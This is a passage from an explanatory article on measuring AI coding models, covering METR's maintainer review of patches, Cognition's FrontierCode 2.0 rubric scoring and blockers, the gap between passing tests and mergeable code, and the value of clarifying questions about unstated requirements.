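The reasons patches were not mergeable changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core functionality. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of mergeable patches barely rose, but many failures shifted from the tests to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. The last two differences would be almost invisible in test scores.

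METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets a reviewer's comments and tries again. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. The review was somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally rely on. It was also lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though real projects often require tests.

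The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and current models are much stronger. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so these results don't show how large the gap is now.

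### FrontierCode 2.0

Having maintainers read every patch is slow, and the 68% shows how much their decisions vary. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead has maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Maintainers spend more than 40 hours building each task from their own projects, and they list what they would require of a change. Software and language models then check each new patch against the list.

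The task descriptions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and come with the project's general guidelines on testing and style. The language model has to work out the rest from the existing code. Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and others cover qualities such as readability. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $c_k$ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it doesn't, a patch that meets every blocker scores

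$$\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A patch that misses any blocker scores zero.

Several of the checks address problems that ordinary tests have with open-ended requests. One runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Another limits which files a patch may change. A third has a language model adapt the reference tests to the patch, so that a correct solution doesn't fail just because it uses a different function name. This reduces false rejections, but the language model can introduce grading errors.

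Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives more weight than the previous version to what the company calls thoroughness. These criteria cover unstated conditions for correctness that a model should be able to infer from the instructions and the code. For example, an issue may report a bug in one place when the same bug also exists in a closely related part of the program. A thorough patch fixes both. It is reasonable to assume the issue's author wants this, but a model also has to avoid unrelated changes, and deciding which changes are related takes judgment.

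*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists November 2026 scores of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, which could account for some of its lead over that model, but Fable scored lower at its maximum setting than at the one below.

Fable's 49.1% is an average score, and the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge is probably higher. Suppose a model writes two patches. One meets every blocker but misses quality criteria that carry a fifth of the weight, so it scores 80%. The other misses a blocker and scores 0%. The average is 40%, although half of the patches are mergeable. Since no patch can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable's attempts must have met every blocker.

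It is also hard to tell how much of the missing 50.9% comes from unstated requirements, because the new version of the benchmark has both larger tasks and stricter standards. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on the new one, and the open model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

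### Whether a merge decision measures correctness

The request in one task from the first version of FrontierCode was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings to the error stream, and to use it for every warning in the project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the same stream. The patch produces the same screen output as the reference solution, but it missed a blocker.

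Lu and colleagues explain that if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` prints, only the first line of each warning would go to the new place. That is a good reason to reject the patch in a project that people will maintain for years. It is less clear whether the patch is incorrect. The request was to put "all warning logs" through the function, which arguably includes every line of a warning, but a program that prints the right text arguably meets the request too.

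So maintainers judge more than correctness. They consider whether the patch solves the stated problem, but also whether the code will be easy to read, test and change. How much these extra qualities matter depends on how the code will be used. Variable names don't matter to the bakery's owner, who needs one plan for tomorrow, but they matter a good deal to someone who takes over the program next year. A single score can't serve both people, so it would help to report functional failures separately from style failures, as METR's categories do.

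FrontierCode 2.0's standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle cases that the merged change had missed. Some changes that maintainers accepted might therefore fail the benchmark. A test of human-written changes, like METR's, would show how often that happens.

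Readers can't easily judge which unstated requirements are fair, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements that its tests assume. Publishing all of these requirements would let models learn the answers, but a benchmark could release a few complete tasks, or describe the kinds of hidden requirement and how many failures each kind causes.

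### Questions before the code

Some of these difficulties would disappear if the language model asked clarifying questions before it wrote anything. The bakery's owner could say in a few seconds whether revenue or storage costs matter more, and the request would then have a definite solution. Haing and colleagues cite earlier research in which ambiguous requests cut test pass rates by about 80%, and other research in which clarifying questions raised pass rates. They also note that models rarely ask such questions unless someone prompts them to.

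Asking about everything would be tiresome, and Cognition argues that users increasingly want agents to work without repeated clarification. A language model could ask only about choices that affect the result. For the bakery, it could solve the problem once to maximize revenue and once to maximize revenue minus storage costs. If flour cost only 0.5 per kilogram to store, both solutions would be four cakes, and the model would not need to ask which objective the owner meant. At a cost of 2 per kilogram, the solutions differ, so the model has reason to ask.

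The same idea works for programs. A language model can write several, look for an input on which their results differ, and ask the user which result is right. People often find it easier to choose between two results than to explain a rule. But DevIntent suggests a weakness, because Claude's programs for the same problem nearly always either all broke a hidden rule or all followed it. When every program makes the same assumption, comparing their results won't reveal that the request left a choice open.

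Clarifying questions are less useful for requirements that people take for granted. An owner asked to confirm that the number of loaves can't be negative would soon stop answering, and a developer who asks for a patch expects it to follow the project's conventions. A model can usually find these rules in the existing code or in written guidelines.

Unexpressed wishes are the hardest to discover because nothing prompts anyone to bring them up. Nobody would think to ask, for example, whether a list should be sorted differently when two of its numbers have an even sum. Showing the user a result may work better than asking questions. A bakery owner who reads "this plan makes four cakes and no bread" will probably mention the regular customers who buy bread, and the next version of the request can include them.

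Most of the benchmarks described so far can't measure whether a language model asks about unstated requirements, because they grade a finished output and provide no user to answer questions. To measure this, a benchmark would need a simulated or real user with a definite preference, and a reference answer for each preference the user might have. It would also have to count the questions, since a model that asked twenty could score well on correctness and still be tedious to use.
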